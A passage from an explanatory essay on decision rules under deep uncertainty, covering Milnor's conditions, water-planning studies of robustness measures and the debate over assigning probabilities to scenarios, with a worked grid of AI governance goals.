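Removing dominated goals doesn't help with near misses. At a threshold of 5, the cheaper form of verification would beat a goal that scores 4, 9, 9 and 4 by three cells to two, even though the losing goal has a much higher average (6.5 against 3.75) and a much better worst score (4 against 0). The choice makes sense only if reaching 5 matters far more than any other difference on the scale. If it doesn't, the analyst can also require every goal to reach a minimum score in every cell. A minimum of 2 would exclude the cheaper form of verification, with its score of 0, and keep the original.

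### A rule of thumb for institutions

Thorstad defends RDM and related methods by distinguishing a *criterion of rightness*, which determines which choice is right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a way of reaching a choice in practice. A good procedure need not refer to the criterion. For example, parents who act out of love may do more good than parents who calculate the expected value of every kindness. Similarly, someone can believe that the right policy is the one with the highest expected value and still use another method to look for it. Thorstad treats methods for deep uncertainty as heuristics, or rules of thumb, that suit large institutions.

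One argument for using satisficing thresholds is that a full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem can be enormously expensive to build. Thorstad reports that reputable consultants often refuse to build one because they couldn't make it reliable. Another argument is that a complex model can fit sparse data too closely and then predict badly. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research on Simon's idea and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not.

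Thorstad also argues that these methods suit institutions such as governments and large companies, which can afford computer modelling, make decisions in groups and often face high stakes. One example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century. The planners risked leaving historic districts exposed if the walls were too low and wasting billions of pounds if they were too high. Climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead, so the planners supplemented traditional analysis with methods for deep uncertainty.

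If the methods are rules of thumb, the case for them depends on how well they work, and there is little direct evidence about that for long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run results of decisions made with it. Existing evaluations mostly examine how people use and view the tools.

The defence also supports the whole method more strongly than it supports the threshold count. Much of RDM's value may come from building the model, searching for new policies and looking for counter-examples, which an analyst can do with any decision rule. Counting also saves little effort in a table of four goals and four cells, because averaging sixteen numbers is easy. A threshold saves more work earlier, when experts need only judge whether each outcome would be acceptable rather than score it from 0 to 10.

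## How far the rules disagree: a theorem and the modelling studies

No decision rule can meet all of the conditions that seem reasonable. The mathematician John Milnor (1951) showed this in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that compared the rules by the conditions each one meets. His result doesn't show how often the rules disagree about real decisions, but several modelling studies have since tried to measure this.

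### Four rules, four winners

In a textbook on practical decision-making, Danielson and Ekenberg reproduce a small table by Milnor in which each of four rules selects a different option.

| Option | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Equal weighting |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Maximin |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Hurwicz, if a is above 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Minimax regret |

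Option A averages 1.25, and the others each average 1. B is the only option whose worst score is above 0. C has the highest best score, so it wins under the Hurwicz rule when the weight on the best score exceeds one quarter. D is never more than 1 point behind the best option in any scenario, while A and C fall as much as 2 points behind and B as much as 3.

### The conditions that separate the rules

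Milnor proposed ten conditions. The four rules all meet some of them, for example that the order of the cells should not matter, and that an option with a higher score than another in every cell should rank above it. Three conditions separate the rules:

- **Duplication.** Splitting a cell into two cells with identical scores should change nothing, because the number of columns depends on how the analyst describes the future.
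- **Added option.** Adding an option to the list should not reorder the options already on it.
- **Added constant.** Adding the same number to every score in one cell should change nothing, because everyone gets that bonus whichever option they choose.

| Condition | Equal weighting | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added option | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
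| Added constant | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Earlier sections gave examples of most of these failures. The winner changed under equal weighting when two cells were split by takeoff speed, under minimax regret when the shutdown power was added to the list, and under maximin when every score in the last column rose by 5. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) confirm the failures of maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret, but wrongly list duplication as a condition that every rule meets. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues state in *Characterizing cautious choice* (2008) that equal weighting fails it, and Danielson and Ekenberg report that it is the only condition on their list that equal weighting fails.

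Milnor did not include satisficing among his rules. A rule that counts the cells in which a goal reaches a fixed threshold meets only the added-option condition. It fails the duplication condition for the same reason as equal weighting. It also fails the added-constant condition, because adding the same constant to every goal's score in a cell can lift one goal over the threshold and change the ranking. At a threshold of 3, incident response passes in four cells of the worked table and verification in three. If the scorers add 1 point to every score under short timelines and hard alignment, both goals pass in four cells.

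### Why no rule meets them all

The worked table can show why the conditions conflict. Licensing scores 9, 8, 3 and 1. A variant with one point moved from the first column to the last would score 8, 8, 3 and 2. Subtracting 8, 8, 3 and 1 from the corresponding columns of both goals leaves licensing with 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the variant with 0, 0, 0 and 1.

These rows differ only in which cell has the point, so if the order of the cells doesn't matter, the two goals are equally good. By the added-constant condition, the subtraction doesn't change how the goals compare, so licensing and the variant are also equally good. Moving a point from one cell to another therefore doesn't change how good a goal is. By repeating such moves, we can turn licensing into a goal that scores 5.25 everywhere and verification into one that scores 5 everywhere. The first is better in every cell, so licensing must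 rank above verification.

The same steps work for any pair of goals. A rule must therefore rank goals by their plain average if it meets the added-option and added-constant conditions, ignores the order of the cells, and never ranks a goal above one that beats it in every cell. Ranking by plain average is equal weighting, which fails the duplication condition.

This conclusion does not follow under the other rules, because a step of the argument fails under each of them. Under maximin, moving a point from the 9 to the 1 is an improvement, because the worst score rises from 1 to 2. Under minimax regret, the comparison of two goals can depend on which other goals are on the list. The argument adds imaginary variants, which can set new best scores and so change the regrets of the original goals.

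An analyst with probabilities can reject a different step, the assumption that the cells are interchangeable. If short timelines are more likely than long ones, moving a point from a long-timeline cell to a short-timeline one is a gain. Expected value with real probabilities still meets all three conditions in the table, because splitting a cell also splits its probability. Milnor's conflict therefore arises for people who know nothing about which cell is more likely.

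Gustafsson's proof, described with equal weighting, reaches a similar conclusion but replaces the added-constant condition with the condition that a goal must rank above every goal it dominates. Lexicographic maximin, which breaks ties by comparing second-worst scores, meets that condition but fails duplication. For example, it ties a goal that scores 2 and 1 across two cells with a goal that scores 1 and 2. If the second cell is split into two identical cells, the scores become 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2, and the second goal wins because its second-worst score is higher.

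### Where maximin's caution comes from

Milnor also worked out which conditions single out each rule, and Puppe and Schlag (2006) set out the proof for maximin in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* showed that if someone keeps the duplication and added-option conditions but gives up the added-constant condition, only the best and worst scores can matter. Many rules are still possible, from very hopeful to very cautious.

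One more condition removes all of them except maximin. A coin toss between two equally good options must be at least as good as either one, where the toss's score in each cell is the average of the two options' scores. If one option scores 1, 0, 0 and another scores 0, 1, 0, the Hurwicz rule gives each a value of a, the weight on the best score. The coin toss scores one half, one half and 0, so its value is half of a. That is worse than either option if a is above 0, so only a = 0, which is maximin, satisfies the condition.

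A reader who finds maximin too pessimistic has a reason to doubt the condition on coin tosses, because the other conditions in the proof are compatible with optimism. The condition looks mild, though, and Mosquera and colleagues describe it as standard.

### Choosing which condition to give up

TU Delft's slides recommend equal weighting for policy analysis because they consider the added-option condition particularly important, the added-constant condition less important and the duplication condition not important at all. Danielson and Ekenberg also suggest that the duplication condition may be too strong, since a changed table could be seen as a new decision problem.

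That defence is weak for AI scenario grids. An analyst who adds takeoff speed to a grid has not changed the decision the government faces or learned anything new about timelines. The columns are among the most arbitrary parts of such a grid, so duplication matters more than in a problem with fixed states, such as the four suits in a pack of cards.

It is better to choose a rule by asking which part of the table is least settled. Equal weighting is risky if the panel can't agree how finely to divide the future. Minimax regret is risky if lobbyists or ministries are still proposing goals. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule are riskiest when experts agree on how the goals compare within each cell but not on how bad the cell is overall, which may well be usual when timelines are short and alignment is hard.

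### Three steps behind every rule

Milnor's conditions show how the rules differ in principle. McPhail and colleagues describe every robustness measure more practically, as a sequence of three steps. An analyst transforms the scores, selects the scenarios that will count, and summarises the scores for those scenarios in one number.

| Rule | Transform scores | Select scenarios | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
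| Equal weighting | Keep as they are | All | Average |
| Maximin | Keep as they are | The worst | Nothing to combine |
| Hurwicz | Keep as they are | The best and the worst | Weighted average |
| Minimax regret | Convert to regret | The one with the largest regret | Nothing to combine |
| Satisficing | Convert to pass or fail | All | Share of passes |

McPhail and colleagues use the steps to match a rule to a decision. If a city must not run out of water, pass or fail is the natural transformation. If planners also worry about building expensive plants that turn out not to be needed, they can apply regret to cost. The choice of scenarios depends on how bad failure would be. A water shortage in a city justifies using extreme scenarios, while a stream restoration project can use a wider or milder set.

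They also suggest that satisficing becomes very cautious when the threshold is very demanding. The worked table is a counterexample. Raising the threshold from 3 to 8 changes the choice from incident response, whose worst score is 3, to licensing, whose worst score is 1.

### Tests on three water systems

McPhail and colleagues then measured how often the rules agree, using computer models of three water systems:

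- **Adelaide, Australia.** The 72 options combined desalination plants, stormwater schemes and household rainwater tanks, built at different times. The 125 scenarios combined emissions pathways with climate models. Each option's score was the share of years in which supply would meet demand.
- **Lake Como, Italy.** The 19 options were policies for releasing water from the lake, tested in 28 climate scenarios for the end of the century. One score measured how often the lake stayed below flood level, and another how much of the demand for irrigation water the policy met.
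- **The Waas.** This is a hypothetical river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The researchers tested 11 flood-protection plans in 3,000 scenarios and scored damage and casualties separately.

For each pair of rules, they checked whether both rules put each pair of options in the same order. The table below gives the percentage of option pairs on which the rules agreed. *Maximax*, in the last row, selects the option with the highest best score, so it is the Hurwicz rule with a = 1.

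| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal weighting | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Equal weighting and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Hurwicz and equal weighting | 90 | 95 | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Hurwicz and minimax regret | 93 | 98 | 89 | 100 | 87 |
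| Maximin and Hurwicz | 51 | 100 | 84 | 98 | 98 |
| Maximin and maximax | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree on about half of the pairs, so 50 per cent is a better baseline than zero. By that standard most of the figures are high. Equal weighting and minimax regret, which put different goals first in the worked table, agreed on at least 89 per cent of pairs in every test.

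Adelaide's 72 options make 2,556 pairs to compare, but the 11 plans for the Waas make only 55, so a single pair changes the Waas figures by almost 2 percentage points.

### What makes the rules agree

Maximin's low agreement with the other rules in Adelaide is largely due to ties, rather than to ranking options in the opposite order. In the worst scenario, many options have a reliability of 0 per cent, meaning that supply doesn't meet demand in any year. Maximin uses only that scenario, so it ranks those options equally. When another rule separates two options that maximin ties, the pair doesn't count as agreement. This is a real case of the hopeless cell discussed with maximin. The other three rules in the table still agreed with one another on at least 90 per cent of pairs.

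Apart from ties, agreement depends on how similar the rules' three steps are. McPhail and colleagues found that the summarising step matters most. Measures that report an average or a single score mostly agree with each other but often disagree with measures of how the scores are spread out. One such measure of spread, "peakedness", describes the shape of an option's distribution of scores, regardless of whether the scores are high. It agreed with equal weighting on only 9 to 47 per cent of pairs.

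Agreement also depends on the options. If one option beats another in every scenario, all of the main rules will put them in the same order or tie them. The more often two options change order between scenarios, the more the rules can differ. Comparing maximin with maximax is a useful test, because maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes and maximax by their best. For flood damage on the Waas, the two rules agreed on 95 per cent of pairs, so the plan with the better worst case nearly always had the better best case too. For flooding at Lake Como they agreed on 49 per cent, no better than chance.

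In the Lake Como results, how far the rules agreed depended on the objective, even with the same options and scenarios. The "undesirable deviations" measure adds up how far a policy falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios. On flooding, it ranked 92 to 98 per cent of policy pairs in the same order as equal weighting, maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret. On irrigation, that fell to between 6 and 18 per cent, so its ranking was almost the reverse of theirs.

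McPhail and colleagues explain the difference by the effect of warming on Alpine snow. Less snow means less meltwater to fill the lake for summer, but the size of the loss varies between scenarios and policies. If a policy usually delivers plenty of water, its deliveries can probably drop further in a dry scenario, and this measure penalises the drop even if farmers still get more water than under a rival policy. People could therefore recommend opposite policies for the same lake, depending on whether they take "robust" to mean steady or good across scenarios.

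These tests leave out satisficing, although McPhail and colleagues include it in their three-step account. They also score one objective at a time and leave out costs, which probably makes the rules agree more than they would in a full decision. A larger flood wall never lets in more water than a smaller one, so if only flooding is scored, it is at least as good in every scenario. Once cost is included, the smaller wall is better in mild scenarios and the larger one in severe scenarios, so the rules can rank them differently.

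### Other comparisons

*How should robustness be defined for water systems planning under change?* (Herman and colleagues, 2015) compared two measures based on regret with two based on thresholds. According to McPhail and colleagues' summary, the regret measures tended to agree with each other, but the choice of measure could significantly affect which option ranked first. This provides some of the missing evidence on satisficing, and suggests that agreement within a family of rules is weak evidence of agreement between families.

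In *Is robustness really robust?*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) compared maximin, maximax, Hurwicz, minimax regret and equal weighting on the Lake Como policies that McPhail and colleagues later reused. They stressed that the rule should match the decision-maker's preferences, because a poor match can lead people to underestimate the system's performance.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, found more agreement. They modelled a community that benefits from polluting a lake but risks crossing an unknown threshold beyond which algae choke the lake, perhaps permanently. They compared expected utility, the precautionary principle and three versions of robust decision-making. The first version gives up some optimal performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, the second looks for good enough results across a wide range of futures, and the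 third keeps options open.

The three robust versions identified similar strategies, but not every approach agreed with them. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. A planner with many options can often find one that does nearly as well as the optimum on average and much better when the assumptions fail, but a list of four may not include such an option.

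The worked table does have one. Under equal weighting, choosing verification over licensing lowers the average from 5.25 to 5.00 and raises the worst score from 1 to 2. An analyst can decide whether that is a good trade by giving the worst score some extra weight, w, and the average the rest:

combined score = (1 − w) × average + w × worst score

Licensing ranks first if w is below 0.2, verification if it is between 0.2 and about 0.56, and incident response if it is higher. A little caution is therefore enough to replace licensing with verification, but replacing verification with incident response takes much more, because that switch lowers the average by 1.25 points and raises the worst cell by one point.

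Climate economists have tried similar criteria in a version of DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, that includes an abrupt climate threshold. When they gave bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does, near-term spending on emission cuts rose, as did the value of research that would reduce the uncertainty.

### What carries over to a grid of judged scores

The explanation of why rules agree applies to any table, including a small one filled in by experts. The percentages do not.

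One reason is that each water study compares similar options, either different mixes of the same plants and tanks or different schedules for the same lake, and computer searches had already removed poor ones. AI governance goals differ in kind and often suit different futures, so their ranking changes more often from cell to cell. In the worked table, maximin and maximax agree on none of the six pairs of goals, compared with at least 49 per cent agreement in every water test. The scores are invented, so a real panel's table might well show more agreement, but the panel can make the same comparison in a minute to see how much the choice of rule is likely to matter.

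Two rules can also agree on most pairs and still pick different winners. Maximin and minimax regret agree on five of the six pairs in the worked table (83 per cent), but they disagree on the order of verification and incident response, the top two goals under both rules. An agreement figure for the whole ranking can therefore hide a disagreement about which goal comes first, which is what a government choosing a single priority needs to know.

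The scores also differ, because a share of years with enough water is a physical quantity, while a panel's scores may be only ordinal. Coarse scores also produce ties. If the panel rated the goals red for 0 to 3, amber for 4 to 6 and green for 7 to 10, all four would be red under short timelines and hard alignment, and maximin would rank them equally, as it did with many of Adelaide's options.

Errors in judged scores can matter as much as the choice of rule. The panel gave verification a 2 under short timelines and hard alignment. With a 3, it would tie for first place under equal weighting and maximin and still win under minimax regret. With a 4, it would win outright under all three. Two experts could easily differ by 2 points on how well a treaty inspection system would work in a hypothetical future, so when the rules disagree, the panel should recheck the few scores that cause the disagreement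 before it debates the rules.

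## Does attaching probabilities defeat the purpose of scenario analysis?

Expected value requires a probability for every cell, and a rule that counts cells treats them as equally likely. Many scenario planners object to assigning probabilities at all, because they see scenarios as an alternative to forecasting and think probabilities turn them back into forecasts.

People who object to attaching probabilities to scenarios give four main reasons: probabilities draw attention to the most likely future, they require a complete list of outcomes, there is too little evidence for them, and people who disagree about the odds can often agree on a plan anyway. How strong these reasons are depends on what the scenarios are for and whether they are detailed stories or cells in a grid.

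### How planners came to avoid probabilities

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, described sequences of events that could lead to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts that Kahn meant these scenarios as a planning tool, not as predictions, and so had no use for probabilities.

Two companies adapted the idea in the early 1970s. At General Electric, Ian Wilson's team described four possible futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities. At Royal Dutch Shell, Pierre Wack's team described two futures for international oil and gave no probabilities. A colleague recalled Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Wack thought managers already relied too heavily on financial and statistical forecasts, and that scenarios with numbers attached would look like more forecasts.

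Shell's version became the best known. Wilson later dropped probabilities too, and former Shell planners spread the method through a consultancy, Global Business Network. Other planners kept using probabilities. At the Battelle Memorial Institute, where Millett worked, experts listed up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes, and gave every outcome a starting probability. They then judged how each outcome would affect the others, and a computer program adjusted the probabilities to find the most likely combinations. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde report in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability* that the field is still divided over whether to use probabilities.

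### Attention to the likeliest future

Planners use scenarios to stop an organisation from relying on a single forecast. If they label one scenario 50 per cent and three others 20, 20 and 10 per cent, busy managers may prepare for the first and forget the rest. Opponents of assigning probabilities add that the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention, because it contains the greatest threat or opportunity.

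Leaving out probabilities doesn't make people consider all scenarios equally, however. Millett worked on more than 100 scenario projects and found that teams and executives tend to focus on the scenarios they find most interesting, which often reflect wishful thinking. Asking for probabilities made them examine likely futures that they disliked. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, users given three scenarios tend to ignore the high and low ones and treat the middle one as a confident forecast, so many developers provide an even number.

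Expected value takes every cell into account, so the best goal in the most likely cell may not have the highest expected value. Suppose short timelines and easy alignment are independent, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.6. The most likely cell in the worked table is then short timelines with easy alignment, at 0.33, and the state-led project is the best goal there. But licensing has the highest expected value, 5.08 against 4.50 for the project, because the other three cells have a combined probability of 0.67.

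The worry is therefore about how people react to probabilities, rather than about what the formula does with them. Experiments can test that.

### An experiment with a fishery

Phadnis (2017) reports an extensive search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students as participants. Two tested whether scenarios affect people's confidence and reached conflicting conclusions. The third found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Its participants also rated their own decisions as better.

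Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared forecasts and scenarios more directly in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of strategies. The tool presented forecasts in one condition and scenarios in the other. According to Columbia University's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the forecasts were to be best-estimate probabilities.

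The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy, meaning one that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scenario group's greater attention to worst-case futures.

This supports the claim that probabilities can draw attention away from bad but unlikely outcomes, but it doesn't establish that the scenario group chose better. If the probabilities were sound, a strategy that performs well everywhere could still have a lower expected value than a rival, and close attention to the worst case could be the excessive caution that critics see in maximin. The project also compared probabilities with scenarios, whereas an analyst with a scored grid would normally show both together.

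According to Columbia University, earlier research and practice suggested that scenarios help people design additional options and ones that adapt to events. The experiment gives this claim less support, because the two groups explored similarly. This suggests that, with a good tool, people may search just as widely when they see forecasts.

### A complete list of outcomes

Shell's planners had a more technical reason for avoiding probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues explain that probabilities assume a list of every possible outcome, no two of which can happen together. Without such a list, the probabilities need not add up to one, as they must. Shell used scenarios to explore distant futures full of possibilities that nobody had imagined and so nobody could list.

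The objection is correct for detailed stories. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, point out that each one has an "infinitesimal likelihood" of coming true exactly as written. A story about AI with twenty details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are, has about a 1 per cent chance of being right in full. The chance that any one of four such stories comes true is less than 5 per cent, so giving them 25 per cent each would be an error.

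People also make this error easily, because adding details to a story often makes it more convincing even though it becomes less probable. Wright and Goodwin describe how imagining a chain of events, each causing the next, makes the whole chain seem likelier than the separate probabilities imply.

Unlike a story, a cell such as "short timelines with hard alignment" covers every future in which AGI arrives before the cutoff date and alignment is hard. The four cells of the worked table don't overlap, and together they cover every combination on the two axes, so their probabilities can add up to one. *Global-Change Scenarios* makes a similar distinction between a precise scenario and a "thick slice" of futures that resemble it more than they resemble the other scenarios in the set. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the example of electricity prices. A price is very unlikely to follow one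 exact path for years, but planners can sensibly discuss whether it will be high, medium or low.

This works only if the values on each axis are ranges. In a popular method for building two-by-two grids, planners instead choose two extreme values for each axis. Derbyshire and colleagues illustrate it with a mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries. One axis has car sales of either 20 million or 100 million in five years' time, and the other has an interest rate of either −2 or 15 per cent. Sales of 50 million are not on the grid. Derbyshire and colleagues treat the numbers as stand-ins for "low" and "high", and ask which extreme the result will be closer to. Sales below 60 million then count as low and sales above 60 million as high, so the grid also covers the figures between the extremes.

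An AI scenario grid with the values "AGI in five years" and "AGI in twenty years" leaves out AGI in ten, so the timeline has to be divided into ranges that cover every case before anyone assigns probabilities. Alignment difficulty is harder to divide because it has no agreed unit. Two experts who both give easy alignment a probability of 0.6 may mean different things by "easy", so someone has to define the word before asking them for a number.

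### Surprises inside and outside the cells

Even a complete set of cells can leave some important events unspecified. A war over chip factories, for example, could happen in any of the four cells of the worked table. Suppose that under long timelines and hard alignment, verification would score 8 without such a war and 1 with one. A panel that gives the war a 20 per cent chance in that cell should lower the score to 6.6. If the panel keeps the 8, it is treating the war as impossible, or at least too unlikely to matter. So a panel that refuses to assign probabilities to the cells may already have included some in its scores.

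Surprises can also fall outside the axes, such as a form of AI that fits neither "easy" nor "hard". One remedy is to add a cell for "something else". With the probabilities from the expected-value example, the state-led project scores 4.80 and verification scores 4.52. If the panel reserves a probability of 0.1 for "something else" and shrinks the other four probabilities in proportion, verification moves ahead if it scores at least 2.6 points more than the project in the extra cell. But nobody can score the options there, because nobody knows what the cell contains. This part of Shell's objection still holds, although it also applies to maximin and minimax regret, which need a score for every outcome too.

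The economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a measure that does not require a complete list of outcomes. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, describes how people would rate each outcome by how much it would surprise them, from zero (not at all surprised) to completely astonished. Several outcomes can be rated zero. Someone who thinks of a new possibility can therefore add it without changing the other ratings, whereas giving it a probability would mean lowering others. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist about the "essential unity" between this theory and the company's scenario planning.

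An analyst choosing between goals can't use surprise ratings as weights in an average, because they don't add up to one. Shackle's own method compares options by two focal outcomes, one gain and one loss, so like the Hurwicz rule it largely ignores the outcomes in between.

### Thin evidence

Even a complete list of scenarios is of little use if nobody can estimate their probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a particular interest rate twenty years later.

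Wright and Goodwin explain the difficulty in terms of *calibration*. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody can check whether the probability given to a unique event was well calibrated. Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 longer-range predictions by some 280 experts on the political and economic futures of about 60 countries, and found that the experts usually did no better than simple statistical models.

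Probabilities are also hard to estimate for AI. Convergence Analysis observes that forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but that many questions about AI risk have no clear set of similar events. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Derbyshire and colleagues retell an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which Miss Julie considers three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50 per cent chance in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

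Scenario grids make this worse because planners often pick axes that are both important and highly uncertain. Derbyshire and colleagues propose choosing the factors with the least evidence about how they will turn out. That is a sensible way to decide what to explore, but the probabilities attached to the resulting cells will have the weakest support.

The best reply is that the scores have weak support too. A panel that can't say whether short timelines are likelier than long ones still gives verification a 2 under short timelines and hard alignment, which requires judging how well a hypothetical treaty would work on technology that doesn't exist yet. If thin evidence rules out the probabilities, it seems to rule out the table of scores as well.

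Analysts can also express weak evidence by using a wider range of values. *Global-Change Scenarios* recommends considering this before refusing to estimate, but leaves open whether very wide ranges would be useful in practice.

Climate economists have recently tried to show that scenarios can be assigned probabilities. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) estimates the probabilities of different climate policies in two ways. The first starts from economists' views on the best policy and adjusts for governments' tendency to do much less. The second ignores those views and uses the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond a few limits, such as how much of its income the world could plausibly spend on cutting emissions.

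The two methods gave similar results. The median warming by 2100 was about 2.75°C, the chance of exceeding 3°C was around 35 to 40 per cent, and the chance of staying within 1.5°C was never more than a few per cent. Both methods used the same spending limits and the same model of the climate and the economy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Still, it suggests that a few defensible limits can rule out some probabilities even when the evidence is poor. AI analysts have a harder task, since they have no equivalent of the physics that links emissions to temperature.

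### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on the odds

A group that must agree on probabilities first may never reach a decision. Millett reports that, in the experience of opponents of assigning probabilities, teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how likely they are. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) adds that officials tend to believe the experts whose probabilities fit their own values and policy priorities, so an expert's estimate may not settle the argument.

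Lempert (2020) contrasts two ways of working, "agree on assumptions" and "agree on decisions". Under the second, the basis of Robust Decision Making, the group starts with a proposed strategy, looks for the conditions in which it fails, and changes it to reduce those weaknesses. The group's members don't have to agree on a forecast.

The worked table shows how this can happen. Suppose two officials both give easy alignment a probability of 0.2, but one gives short timelines a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.8. Verification has the highest expected value for both, so they can support it together without first settling their disagreement about timelines.

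But their agreement depends on the numbers. If a third official gives short timelines a probability of 0.3, licensing has the higher expected value, by 6.16 to 5.96, and the three officials have to discuss timelines. The only way to find out whether their estimates favor the same option is to ask each official for a probability and calculate the expected values. So the possibility of agreement is a reason not to insist on one shared estimate, but it isn't a reason to avoid estimates.

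### Weights that nobody states

Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios often advise planners to treat all scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. But treating them as equally likely already assigns them probabilities, which depend on how finely someone has divided the future into scenarios.

A choice between goals can also imply a weighting of the scenarios. Compared with licensing, verification scores 4 points less under long timelines with easy alignment, 2 points more under short timelines with easy alignment, 1 point more under short timelines with hard alignment, and the same under long timelines with hard alignment. If the last three scenarios are equally likely, verification has the higher expected value only when the probability of long timelines with easy alignment is below 0.2, so an official who chooses verification is acting as if it is below 0.2.

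An official could answer that the choice came from minimax regret and involved no beliefs about likelihood. This is a fair answer, so the argument from implied weights can't prove that everyone secretly uses probabilities. But likelihood still matters to the official if strong evidence for long timelines and easy alignment would change the decision. If such evidence wouldn't change it, the public may want an explanation.

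Stating weights lets other people criticise them. If a report gives long timelines with easy alignment a probability of 0.15, a reader can ask for the reasons and offer evidence against them. Millett found that asking for probabilities brought out assumptions and biases that purely intuitive scenario work often left hidden. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly because forecasts about AI are unreliable. But it accepts that most strategies will work in only some scenarios, and that planners will then have to decide which scenarios are likelier.

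### The dispute over the UN climate panel's scenarios

Climate researchers have tried leaving out probabilities on a large scale. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. Its researchers argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. They highlighted six, including one with emissions of 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 and another with 5.2 billion.

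The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, disagreed in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

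The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarised both positions. Schneider's side argued that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will invent their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. The other side argued that under deep uncertainty, experts' probabilities may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

Later events supported Schneider's prediction about users. The developers called the six highlighted scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many researchers who needed probabilities for their own studies made them up, by counting scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Most later studies used only two or three of the 40 scenarios, so leaving out probabilities didn't lead researchers to consider the full range either.

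The developers' better argument was that emissions depend on policy. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider it largely impossible to predict how people will act in response to the prediction itself. Suppose a forecast gives high emissions a low probability because it assumes that governments will act. If governments then decide they needn't act because high emissions are unlikely, their inaction makes the forecast wrong. *Global-Change Scenarios* considers this a serious problem when the forecast is for people who make emissions policy, but not when it is for someone such as a port manager, whose decisions hardly affect the climate.

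AI governance is closer to the first case, since some of the goals are meant to change the timing of AGI. Dessai and Hulme suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. An analyst could treat each government policy as a scenario, without assigning it a probability, and ask experts how likely short timelines are under that policy.

*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios mainly project one or a few quantities, and weakest when they are complex narratives. It also describes probabilities as more valuable when users are numerous and varied, because the developers can't explain the scenarios to each of them in person. A published AI grid with two clearly defined axes is a fairly good candidate for probabilities on both counts.

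The dispute has continued. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) collected experts' subjective assessments of these scenarios and reached the conclusion in the title. But in 2025, Rebonato and colleagues wrote that climate scenarios almost never have probabilities attached.

### Three uses of scenarios

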